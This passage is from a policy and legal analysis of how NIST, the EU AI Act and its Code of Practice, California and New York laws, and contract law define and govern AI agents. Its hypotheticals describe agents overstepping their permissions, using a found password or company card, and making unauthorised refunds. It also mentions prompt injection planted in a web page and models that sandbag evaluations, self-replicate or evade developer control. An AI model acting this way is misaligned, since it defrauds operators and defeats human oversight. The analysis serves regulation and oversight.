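Finadium's *NIST finalizes guidelines for adversarial attacks on AI systems* reproduces a note from the time of the 2025 edition that describes the mechanism more concretely. In the note, an agent system may choose from "a configured set of external dependencies" and run their code with templates that the model fills in. For the Lisbon trip, the configured set is the tool list, and a template is a booking form with blanks for the flight and the passenger. The note also warns that hostile text in the model's input could hijack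 the choice. It describes the same structure as the January notice but adds that somebody has to configure the set.

### Checking an agent's code and permissions

Because somebody configures the tools, somebody else can check them. This is the main advantage of defining agents by their parts. An auditor who wanted to know whether the travel company's rebooking service is an agent, and what it could do, might proceed like this:

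1. Read the scaffold's code. If it runs whichever tool the model's output names, and repeats until the model stops, the model chooses the steps. If the code calls the search, then the model, then the booking function, a programmer chose them.
2. List the tools and mark those that can change something outside.
3. Check the account that each tool uses. A tool named "look up booking" may log in with a password that also permits cancellations.
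4. Check which outside addresses the system can reach.
5. Find out who can change any of this, and whether the company keeps a record when they do.

An auditor can follow these steps without judging whether the model has intentions or guessing how carefully a traveller reads the confirmation screen. Two auditors would probably agree on most of the answers, but they might well disagree about whether a manager who approves 200 rankings an hour is "in the loop".

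The approach also separates the two overnight coding assistants that Feng and colleagues' scale puts at the same level. Both are agents, but step 3 would reveal that one holds the password to the company's bank account, and the company could then take it away. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend the same thing in general terms. Their voluntary practices include limiting an agent's access to what its task needs, restricting its network connections to an approved list where possible, and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. NIST's work on agents' identities also separates what an agent has permission to do from what it decides to try, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

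NIST's definition doesn't distinguish actions by their stakes or by whether anyone can reverse them. Choosing a $5 seat upgrade and wiring $50,000 abroad both change external state, so the definition treats them alike. NIST asked in its request about approvals for consequential actions and ways to undo or roll back an agent's work, but it left these considerations out of the definition. Knowing that a product qualifies as an agent therefore tells its owner little about how risky it is.

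The description also omits how good the model is. If a developer replaces the rebooking agent's model with a much better one, the tool list stays the same, although the new agent may use those tools in ways the old one never did.

### Tools added after release

An inspection is valid only for the system the auditor saw. In March, a company could release a service that answers questions about baggage, then connect it to the booking system in June and give it a payment tool in September. The service would come within the scope of NIST's January request only when it was connected to the booking system, perhaps with no change to its name or model. If the product lets users connect their own tools, a customer could make the same change without telling the company.

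NIST asked how updating an agent differs from updating ordinary software or AI that isn't an agent, and what information model developers should pass on to companies that build agents with their models. A developer who sells only the model can't list the agent's tools, because they are part of someone else's product. The company that could list them may be a small firm that has never thought of itself as making agents.

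Some tools are also so general that an auditor learns little from seeing them on the list. "Use a web browser" is a single entry, but a browser can reach every airline's booking page as well as a bank. "Run code" is also a single entry, but an assistant that can write and run programs can make itself new tools that did not exist when the auditor read the scaffold. For such an agent, the password and network checks at steps 3 and 4 matter far more than the names of the tools.

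FedScoop calls agentic AI "a buzzy term for the tech industry". NIST treats "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as other names for AI agent systems, whereas the OECD reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods. A company can therefore market the four-step rebooking workflow as "agentic" and find some respectable usage to support it. If a rule applied only to agents, the same company might describe a real agent as "workflow automation". A buyer can check either label by asking for the tool list and whether the model can change the order of the steps.

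Even an accurate, current list of tools may understate what an agent can do. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to design their security expecting agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An agent with permission only to search fares might find an administrator's password in a badly protected file and use it to issue tickets. The tool list therefore shows only the minimum an agent can change. To estimate the maximum, the agencies recommend that organisations have people and other AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. They recommend using AI systems for this only where a stray action could not harm anything critical.

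## Autonomy as a capability or as unauthorised conduct in frontier AI rules

Rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, cover both what a model can do and what it does without permission. For example, an agent that finds a stray administrator password and uses it to issue tickets has an ability that its tool list did not show, and has also acted without permission. The EU's rules mainly concern what a model can do. Laws in California and New York and new guidance from US federal agencies give more weight to what a model has done without supervision or permission.

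### Designation under Annex XIII

The EU AI Act regulates some models separately from the systems that companies build with them. Providers of general-purpose AI models have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the many products that use them. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model can enter this group in two ways:

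1. It has "high impact capabilities" according to suitable tests. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps.
2. The Commission decides, after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

Point (e) of the annex covers autonomy and tools. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains the criteria, mentions a model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to". Other criteria include the quality or size of the training data and the number of users.

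Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold. The model can work at a computer all day without help, and thousands of companies have connected it to their software. The presumption doesn't apply, but the Commission could still designate the model. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in such a decision. But the recital calls for an overall assessment and sets no particular level of autonomy, so the developer can't work out in advance whether its model qualifies and can only ask the Commission to reconsider after a designation.

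The phrase about tools is odd because a model's tools differ from one product to another. The EU's code of practice for these models addresses this by treating "versions with access to different tools" as versions of one model, so a provider has to consider them together.

### Two kinds of autonomy in the Code of Practice

Independent experts, including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, led the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Providers can follow its Safety and Security chapter to show that they comply with the Act's rules on systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, but Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

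The chapter's first appendix sorts sources of risk into three groups:

- Capabilities, or what a model is able to do. These include "capabilities to operate autonomously", long-term planning, tool use and evading human oversight.
- Propensities, or what a model tends to do. Examples are disregarding legal duties and resisting changes to its goals.
- Affordances and context, or what the model's surroundings allow. These include access to tools, interactions with other AI systems, and the "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)".

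Autonomy therefore appears twice, with different meanings. The overnight coding assistant's capability to operate autonomously stayed the same all day, but its "degree of model autonomy" rose when the developer turned approvals off. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers must examine sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities.

Capabilities matter most, however, when a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. Providers must define risk tiers by capabilities and may add propensities or other measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The Code doesn't say how much autonomy puts a model in a given tier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers providers a template in which one unacceptable tier covers models that "can autonomously execute cyberattacks" of a certain sophistication.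 Developers were using such thresholds before the Code existed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes among its examples autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps itself running.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests this kind of autonomy. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks models on three groups of "autonomy tasks": skills a model would need before it could do anything hazardous, simplified AI research, and simplified self-replication. A high score shows that a model can do such a task when a tester sets it, but not that it would start one unprompted.

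The Code also requires every provider to assess loss of control, which it describes as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Deception, self-replication and resistance to new goals could all lead to loss of control. Loss of control is different from a lack of supervision, since a company can leave an agent alone for a month and still control it, as long as the agent stops when told to. If the agent ignored that command, it would be out of control even under supervision.

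Some of the Code's safeguards are aimed at agents. It suggests ways to identify models, special protocols for agents to communicate with each other, and tools for monitoring incidents. It also lists AI models, along with disgruntled employees, as possible "insider threats", and calls for isolated environments that would make it harder for a model to steal its own weights (the numbers set during training that make up the model).

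### Unsupervised crime and evasion in California and New York

California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and to assess that risk, according to the AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) summary. A catastrophic risk is one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

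- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, either a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The second item depends on whether anyone was supervising the model, and the third on whether the model escaped supervision. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to extort money from a chain of hospitals and leaves it to run overnight. The agent has not evaded its user, because it is doing what the user asked, but its conduct could still fall under the second item because nobody is overseeing it. If the criminal checked the agent's log every hour, a defence lawyer might argue that this was supervision, and a court would have to decide whether it was "meaningful".

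Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which the law lists separately. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The law does not define loss of control, and the injury requirement is strict. A model that slipped away from its developer and stole $10 million without hurting anyone would not meet it. (The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summary adds major property damage, but the wording in the Assembly's analysis does not.)

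The Forum also lists a model "deliberately evading developer safeguards" as a reportable incident. Nobody has to be hurt for this to count, but the model must have used deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out doesn't count. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

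Harm that a model causes in combination with other software is not a catastrophic risk if the model "did not materially contribute" to it, an exclusion that matters particularly for agents. For example, the model's developer has a good argument that the law does not apply if a fault in the scaffold sends every payment twice, but a much weaker one if the model itself output the second payment request.

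New York has moved close to this approach. An amendment repealed and replaced the original text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amended Act defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, as California does, and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

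The amended Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a developer's activities will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in damage. Either harm must arise "from a single incident involving a frontier model", according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act also requires reports of critical safety incidents. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, each report must state why the incident qualifies and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. Internal use matters because a developer's own agents can do damage before any customer has access to them.

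In a report on preparing for loss of control, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) list California's law and the EU Code together as rules that address it. They treat loss of control as a matter of degree. But the two texts use the phrase for different stages. The Code covers the risk that people will lose control, so a provider can find evidence of that risk in a test. California's list of incidents covers cases where control has already been lost and someone has died or been injured.

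### What counts as "uninstructed"

The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA set a much lower threshold of harm for an incident. They followed a series of incidents in which agents in training or tests took unauthorised actions. An "SI control incident" happens when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to limit the task or keep people in charge. Nobody outside the company has to be affected. The practices separately define a near-miss as an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one.

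"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. The agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection (text planted to hijack the agent) or a backdoor.

The traveller tells the Lisbon booking agent to pay only with a personal card. In the first case, the personal card is declined, so the agent finds a company card number in an old email and uses that. This is a control incident if the action is significant enough. In the second case, a thief has hidden text in a hotel's web page instructing AI systems to pay with any company card they can find, and the agent does so. The company loses the same amount of money, but the agent was following the thief's instruction.

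These cases should be separated because the first calls for a change to the model or its limits, while the second calls for better protection against attackers. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) notes that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Some control incidents involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders and making payments without authorisation.

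The distinction is less helpful to those an agent has harmed. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion of injected actions a blind spot. He also objects that the practices are written for organisations that train and test agents, although agents often harm companies that do neither. The second objection seems stronger from a victim's position. A victim usually can't tell from its own records whether someone else's agent was hijacked or broke its rules unprompted.

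This definition doesn't depend on supervision. An agent may cause a control incident by breaking a rule even under close supervision, but not by working alone for a week if it follows every rule. The agent doesn't need a new goal either. In the first card example, the agent was still trying to buy the ticket it had been told to buy, so it would not be autonomous in the ISO/IEC sense.

The definition depends on the operator's rules. If the traveller had said "get me to Lisbon, whatever it takes", it would be hard to say whether using the company card was uninstructed. The word "implicit" helps a little, since most people would assume that an agent shouldn't spend their employer's money. But a company that gives its agents vague instructions will have fewer clear breaches to report. The agencies try to prevent this by advising operators to spell out each task's scope and limits.

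### A test result, a setting and an event

A hypothetical case makes it easier to compare the evidence these provisions require. A developer hides an administrator's password in a test network, and its new model finds and uses the password in 7 out of 10 trials. A travel company then connects the model to its live refund system and lets it work overnight without approvals. Three weeks later, the model is instructed only to fix a bug, but it finds a real password and refunds 4,000 customers who were owed nothing.

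The 7 successes are a test result that could put the model in a higher risk tier under the Code. They would not be a control incident if the tester had told the model to get in by any means.

The overnight arrangement is a deployment setting. It matters under the Code, where tool access and oversight count as sources of risk, but the model's developer may not know about it. No one has broken a rule, so there is nothing to report under the American provisions.

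The refunds are an event, and a control incident in the agencies' sense. California's loss-of-control rule would not cover them, because nobody was hurt. Under the Code, the developer might have to report within five days if this is a "serious cybersecurity breach", or within 15 days if it is serious harm to property. Either deadline would apply only if the model's involvement led to the harm, whether or not anyone instructed the model.

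| Provision | Main evidence | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XIII(e) | Test results and facts about tools | Before or after release |
| Code, risk tiers | Test results | Before release and at later checks |
| Code, affordances | Deployment settings | When the provider learns of them |
| Code, serious incidents | An event involving the model | After harm |
| California and New York, catastrophic risk | An assessment of foreseeable harm | Before harm |
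| California and New York, critical safety incidents | An event, in most cases with serious harm | Afterwards |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | An event, the operator's rules and the source of any instruction | Afterwards, even if no outsider is harmed |

Events are harder to use as evidence than they look. To show that the refunds were uninstructed, an investigator needs the agent's instructions, a record of what it read and some assurance that nobody tampered with either. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend that operators define each agent's boundaries in advance and plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. They also advise preserving the model's weights and environment as far as an investigation needs them.

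### Testing models before anyone connects them

Rules about events apply only after something has gone wrong, so they work poorly when the damage can't be undone. The refunds could probably be recovered, but it might be very hard to recover a model that had copied itself to servers in several countries. Under the Code, a provider may therefore proceed with a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable, and it must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, though some delay is allowed.

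Testing the model is also efficient, because many agent products share a few models and one careful test can inform decisions about many of those products. The developer can see things its customers can't, such as how a version with few safeguards behaves. The Code gives testers access to that version and suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

However, a capability has little effect until somebody gives the model access to other systems. The model that used a stray password in 7 trials out of 10 is no danger to a refund system if it only translates menus and has no tools. The test result also depends on the scaffold and tools that the testers supplied, and it can understate what the model can do. The Code warns that a model might recognise an evaluation and deliberately do badly, and Recital 111 says that people may understand a model's full range of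 capabilities better after its release.

But other people can give a model access to more tools later. The developer of the menu translator may sell the same model to a travel company, which connects it to a bank. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, it can't stop this or take the model back. A test limited to the tools a model has on release day would miss important later uses like this one.

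The Code accounts for this reply by requiring testers to match the scaffolding and tools they expect the model to be used with, and to be as good at drawing out its abilities as the people who might misuse it. A provider must update its report if new tools or uses undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. If the provider itself adds the tools, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

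This answers the objection well for models that anyone can download. It is less convincing for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can watch for dangerous uses and cut customers off. Even then, the developer has to know what a customer has connected to the model. The Code requires testers to consider existing integrations of similar models only "if such integrations are known" to the provider, and one travel company's refund system is unlikely to be among them. The travel company knows what it has connected, but the Code applies only to the model's provider, so the company has no duty under it to check anything before the first night's work.

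## Agents defined as delegates in contract, liability and identity rules

A travel company that connects an AI model to its refund system may have no duties under the EU's Code, but it will struggle to deny responsibility for what the system does. Contract and liability laws treat software as acting for a person, one of the five common senses of agency. They determine who is treated as having acted, mostly regardless of how the software produced the action.

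Suppose a café chain in Sacramento uses an AI purchasing agent, and the manager tells it to reorder 40 cases of oat milk. The usual brand is out of stock, so the agent orders 40 cases of an oat and almond blend from the same wholesaler, whose computer confirms the order. No person reviews the order. A barista later serves the blend to a customer with a nut allergy, who ends up in hospital. The chain wants to return the milk, the customer wants compensation, and both want to know who placed the order.

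### The "electronic agents" of 1999

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records or performances", wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual". The Act is a model text for US states, and California was the first to enact it, according to the American Corporate Counsel Association (2001). The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has nearly the same definition, but specifies that nobody reviews the action at the time it happens.

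Neither definition mentions goals, learning or judgment. In one of the commissioners' examples, a carmaker's computer orders parts when its data fall within programmed limits, and the supplier's computer confirms the order because it also falls within programmed limits. Both computers are electronic agents, as is the software that takes orders for an online bookshop. The script that buys a concert ticket at nine in the morning also qualifies, although NIST's January description of agents excludes it because the script contains no model.

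An electronic agent's actions bind the person who uses it, whether or not anybody reviewed the transaction. The commissioners call the agent a tool, and reason that people are generally responsible for the results of using their tools because a tool has no will of its own. The name "agent" is slightly misleading because, unlike the software, a human purchasing agent is a separate person in law, whom the chain could sue for ignoring its instructions.

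The commissioners' rule has held up better than their reasoning. They assumed that an electronic agent can do only what its preset programming allows, but nobody programmed the café's agent to buy almonds when the oats ran out. They did foresee that AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly, so a court could treat modern agents differently. But the definition's wording still covers the café's agent, and the chain still chose to use it to make purchases.

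### Whether the chain must keep the milk

The chain probably has a contract with the wholesaler. The Act applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, but their conduct can show that they have. Massachusetts's version, *Section 14*, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The Act doesn't replace ordinary contract law, so the chain could still argue, for instance, that the order was a mistake.

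UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, took a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. It adopted the Model Law in July 2024 for countries to enact if they wish, and published the text with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without "the necessary review or intervention" of a person. The drafters included "necessary" so that human oversight alone would not exclude a system. They covered both software that always gives the same output for the same input and less predictable systems, including AI. They avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because these might imply that software has an independent will.

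Under the Model Law, a court would work out whose order this was as follows:

1. If the chain and the wholesaler have agreed on a procedure for attributing orders, the court follows it.
2. If they haven't, the order belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose.
3. An unexpected result is not enough by itself to change the answer.

The second step can be difficult when several companies are involved in the system. The guide suggests looking at who deployed it, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what kind of contract it was and what is normal in the trade. Here these factors point to the chain, even if a software company runs the agent on its own servers. If the wholesaler had instead offered the agent free on its website and set it to substitute blends when oat milk ran out, the chain would still have asked for the milk, but the wholesaler would have controlled the settings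 and profited from the substitution. The guide's test is who has the strongest link to the order, but it doesn't rank the factors, so a court could choose either company.

Businesses can avoid this argument by settling the matter in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), drafted in collaboration with UNCITRAL, provides terms for this purpose. The European Law Institute (ELI) had not approved the draft as of May.

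Countries can also adopt an optional exception for unexpected actions. It would stop the wholesaler from relying on the order if the chain could not reasonably have expected the order and the wholesaler knew or should have known that the chain didn't expect it. The chain might be able to prove the first condition, but the second would be much harder to prove because the wholesaler received an order of normal size for a product it sells. If the agent had ordered 40,000 cases for six cafés, the wholesaler should have known that the chain didn't expect the order.

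The exception also covers programming errors and interference by outsiders. If a thief had hijacked the agent, the chain would therefore have to meet the same two conditions as if the agent had gone wrong on its own. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA separates these cases because an operator needs to know what to repair. That distinction doesn't matter to the wholesaler, which only needs to know whether the purchase binds the chain.

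Somebody has to bear the loss from an order that the chain didn't want and couldn't predict. Making the chain pay may seem harsh, but is justified because it chose the agent, benefits from it and can limit what it buys, while the wholesaler can't see how the agent works. UNCITRAL also wants to avoid having one contract law for people and another for machines. These arguments are persuasive between businesses but weaker for a consumer whose shopping app has no settings to adjust. The Model Law does, however, leave consumer protection laws in force.

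### The defence that California removed

Whether the chain must pay for the milk is a separate question from whether it must compensate the customer. UNCITRAL treats attribution as a step that ordinarily comes before applying liability rules, and it leaves those rules to other laws.

California's AB 316, one of those other laws, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If the customer sued, this rule would apply to both the café chain and the company that developed the agent.

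AB 316 covers AI in general and was not written specifically for purchasing agents. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), the bill's author refers to cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm, which a chatbot can do without any tools. The law's definition of AI resembles the OECD's, including the statement that systems vary in their level of autonomy, and sets no minimum level.

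AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable. Defendants cannot shift blame to the agent, but they can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and, according to AGORA's summary, other people's share of the fault. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill cites the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. A customer who sued for negligence would still have to show who was careless. It might be the manager, who never told the agent to avoid nuts, the barista, who didn't read the carton, or the developer, who released an agent that substitutes foods without checking for allergens.

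The difference between a permitted and a forbidden argument can be small. The developer cannot argue that the agent chose the blend autonomously, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen that choice. Both arguments rely on the agent's unpredictability, so the developer of a very erratic agent might simply rephrase its defence. Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The customer's lawyer could answer the rephrased defence by arguing that a developer who knows its agent is unpredictable should foresee some bad substitutions, even if it can't foresee this one.

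A related provision in the Model Law prevents a party from escaping the consequences of breaking a law solely because it used an automated system. The provision would cover a simple ordering script, but AB 316 would not, because its definition requires a system that infers how to generate its outputs. This gap probably matters little, since a company would have trouble persuading a court that such a script had acted on its own.

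### What the identity record shows

These rules help little if nobody can prove who placed the order. The café's log might show only that the manager's account ordered the blend at 2:14 a.m., because the manager gave the agent a password. *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a FedScoop opinion piece, points out that such a log doesn't show whether the employee acted, the agent acted for the employee, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task.

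NIST began work on agent identity in February with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which asked companies how agents differ from other software and what information their identities should include. NIST received more than 600 responses. In an August blog post, *Back to the Future*, two NIST specialists reported that people commonly give agents their own passwords. The specialists recommended that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the person or system operating it.

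In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update, they call for each agent to have its own "accountable identity", separate from those of the people and systems it serves. Investigators should be able to trace the agent to whoever launched it. An agent should have only the access it needs, for a limited time, and somebody should be able to revoke that access. A person should become involved when the stakes rise. The system should keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter and that would reveal any tampering.

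If the café chain followed these principles, its record might contain the following entries:

- The manager launched the purchasing agent on Thursday at 4:10 p.m.
- The agent had permission to buy groceries from two wholesalers until midnight on Friday, up to a total of $2,000.
- The agent ordered 40 cases of the blend at 2:14 a.m. on Friday for $1,440.

An investigator could conclude that the manager did not place the order personally and that the agent stayed within its permissions, which set no limit on allergens. These findings would help the chain prevent another bad order, and they might help the customer's lawyer argue that somebody set the permissions carelessly. They wouldn't explain why the model's output named the blend or settle how much of the blame belongs to the barista.

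The phrase "accountable identity" can fit the legal view of the agent as a tool. NIST wants a separate log entry for the agent so that investigators can trace its actions to a person. A separate login does not make the agent answerable for its own mistakes, since it gives the agent no legal standing and the agent has no money to pay the customer.

NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards do not fully meet every principle. Many agents use a long-lived key, a string of characters that gives access to another company's service. Anyone who has the key can use it, so a log that records only the key doesn't prove which agent acted. Delegation from one agent to another is also a problem. If the purchasing agent asks a second agent to compare prices, the record has to cover both agents, and the second should receive only the authority it needs for that job.

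Consumer agents are harder still, because a business has little or no control over a customer's agent. NIST warns that the business may struggle to tell the agent from the customer if the two share a password. United Airlines would have this problem enforcing its ban on unapproved AI agents if a booking agent logged in as the traveller.

### The same order from a simpler or closely supervised system

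Changing a few facts in the café story shows which ones affect the answers. The second column assumes a law like the Model Law, including its optional exception.

| Change to the story | Does the order bind the chain? | What would a good identity record add? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager approves the order before the agent sends it | Yes | Who approved it, and when |
| A fixed script picks the blend from a list of substitutes | Yes | Who launched the script |
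| The developer installs a much more capable model | Yes | Little, unless it includes the model's version |
| The agent orders 40,000 cases | Probably not | Whether the order exceeded the agent's spending limit |

A major advantage of defining agents by whom they act for is that the wholesaler gets the same answer in the first three cases, without having to inspect the chain's software or find out who was awake at 2:14. The chain can't escape the contract by calling its agent "autonomous" or "workflow automation". The approach also works well when the issue is authority, because investigators can compare what the agent did with what someone allowed it to do.

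But defining an agent as a delegate leaves out how well the agent itself performs. Two purchasing agents at the same company could have identical permissions and be assigned to the same manager, even if one misreads an order once a year and the other does so every day. Contract law would bind the company equally to both agents' orders, and their identity records would look alike until the mistakes began.

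Supervision is barely part of the definition either. NIST's principle about involving people when the stakes rise is advice on managing agents, and software used without following that advice is still an agent. NIST also warns that people who get too many requests approve them without thinking, so even a recorded approval can be poor evidence that anybody considered the order. The café might have a record of the manager approving the almond milk even though the manager never read the label.

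## Whether agents need their own legal definition

US contract law has defined "electronic agent" for about 25 years, but the EU AI Act doesn't define "AI agent". Some lawyers think it doesn't need to, because agents are AI systems and the Act already regulates AI systems according to their use. Critics reply that the Act's existing wording misdescribes how agents work, so regulators will check the wrong things.

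### The European Commission's answer

The European Commission says on its help page for the Act that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model, which is subject to the rules for models. An agent also usually has some form of interface, which makes the whole product an AI system, so the rules for systems apply as well.

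The Commission's answer is tentative, despite the word "sufficient". It writes "typically" because people use "AI agent" colloquially for different kinds of products, and it calls the boundary between agents and other AI blurry and still evolving. It describes its regulatory thinking as "only preliminary" and says the AI Office will consider strategies to address the risks of agents if necessary.

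A product can also fit the Act's definition of an AI system but be subject to very few of its rules. Suppose a café chain in Brussels uses an agent to order milk from a wholesaler's computer. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and exploiting people's vulnerabilities apply to the agent, but it is unlikely to break them. The transparency rules, which have applied since August 2026, cover agents meant to interact with people or generate content, and may not cover one that only sends orders to another computer.

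Most of the Act's other duties apply only to high-risk systems, and will start in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain other EU laws, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education. An agent that restocks a café meets neither condition, so almost none of the Act's duties would apply to it, even though it could spend thousands of euros overnight.

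### The case for leaving the definition alone

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) defends the lack of a separate category for agents. It argues that an agent meets every element of the definition in Article 3(1), and that legislators deliberately described what AI systems do rather than how developers build them so that the definition would not need constant updates. In its view, an agent's duties should depend on the field it works in, its external actions, and whose rights those actions affect.

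An agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails is high-risk under the EU AI Act, because recruitment is one of the areas the Act lists. An agent that looks up customers' orders and processes refunds mainly has to meet transparency and data protection rules, unless a company uses it in credit or insurance decisions, which would make it high-risk too. These agents could all run on the same model with the same kind of scaffold. A legal category of "agents" would group them together even though they need different rules.

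This is a strong argument about duties, but the claim that legislators chose deliberately needs qualifying. The Act was proposed in April 2021, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that lawmakers passed it before agents came into wide use. Legislators chose neutral wording on purpose, but they can hardly have considered whether language models with payment tools needed their own category. Their choice is therefore weak evidence that no such category is needed now.

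Nannini and colleagues also do not think the current rules are easy to follow. They noted in April 2026 that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. One difficulty is distinguishing a change the provider anticipated from a "substantial modification" of the system.

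Law firms have reached similar conclusions about whether existing law covers agents. Steptoe's *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law* describes overlapping laws that apply to agents without naming them. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* says that the missing definition does not exclude agents from the Act, but that compliance becomes harder when a system takes actions rather than only responding.

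### The OECD's survey of definitions

The OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) compares existing definitions of agents with the OECD's own definition of an AI system. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* reports that the paper reviewed 18 sources and sorted their features.

| Element of the OECD's AI-system definition | How often it appears in definitions of AI agents |
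|---|---|
| Objectives | All 18 sources |
| Outputs, usually actions | All 18 sources |
| Autonomy | Most definitions |
| Influence on the environment | Often, but not always |
| Adaptiveness | Often, but not always |
| Inference | Often, though many definitions only imply it |
| Data and input | 4 of 18 sources |

In *Agentic AI*, an article for the French data protection authority (CNIL), Darous (2026) counts around ten definitions in the paper. The two counts may not conflict, since several sources could share a definition.

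The survey supports the European Commission less than it first appears to. It found that everything people commonly expect of an agent already appears in the definition of an AI system, but the method made this result likely, because the OECD sorted the features under headings taken from that definition. None of the headings is "tools", for example, and the definition does not mention them. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, on the OECD's website, describes an AI agent as a partly independent system that senses and affects its surroundings in pursuit of particular goals, adjusts when conditions change, and does so "using tools as needed". The survey therefore shows that agents are a kind of AI system, which few people dispute, but it can't show that nothing else sets them apart. The working paper suggests that future work could sort systems by their access to tools,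 among other features.

The paper also separates autonomy from agency. In PPC Land's account, autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, while agency involves formulating goals independently, reasoning over long periods and adapting a strategy. A thermostat has some autonomy but no agency. The same may be true of the café's purchasing agent, which can work all night unsupervised but only to restock what the manager told it to.

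The OECD's definition of an "AI agent" requires a degree of autonomy but not agency. Feng and colleagues use "agency" in a different sense, which depends on an agent's tools. A law for "AI systems with agency" could therefore cover almost no product on sale or almost every product with a payment tool, depending on which meaning a court adopted.

### Osmond and Jego's four objections

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that existing definitions describe the technology incorrectly. They compared eleven descriptions of agentic AI with technical documentation from six companies, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI. The descriptions include the EU AI Act and guidance from several governments, but also an academic paper on AI that obeys treaties and a press release from the Bank of Singapore, neither of which sets rules.

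Osmond and Jego report four recurring errors:

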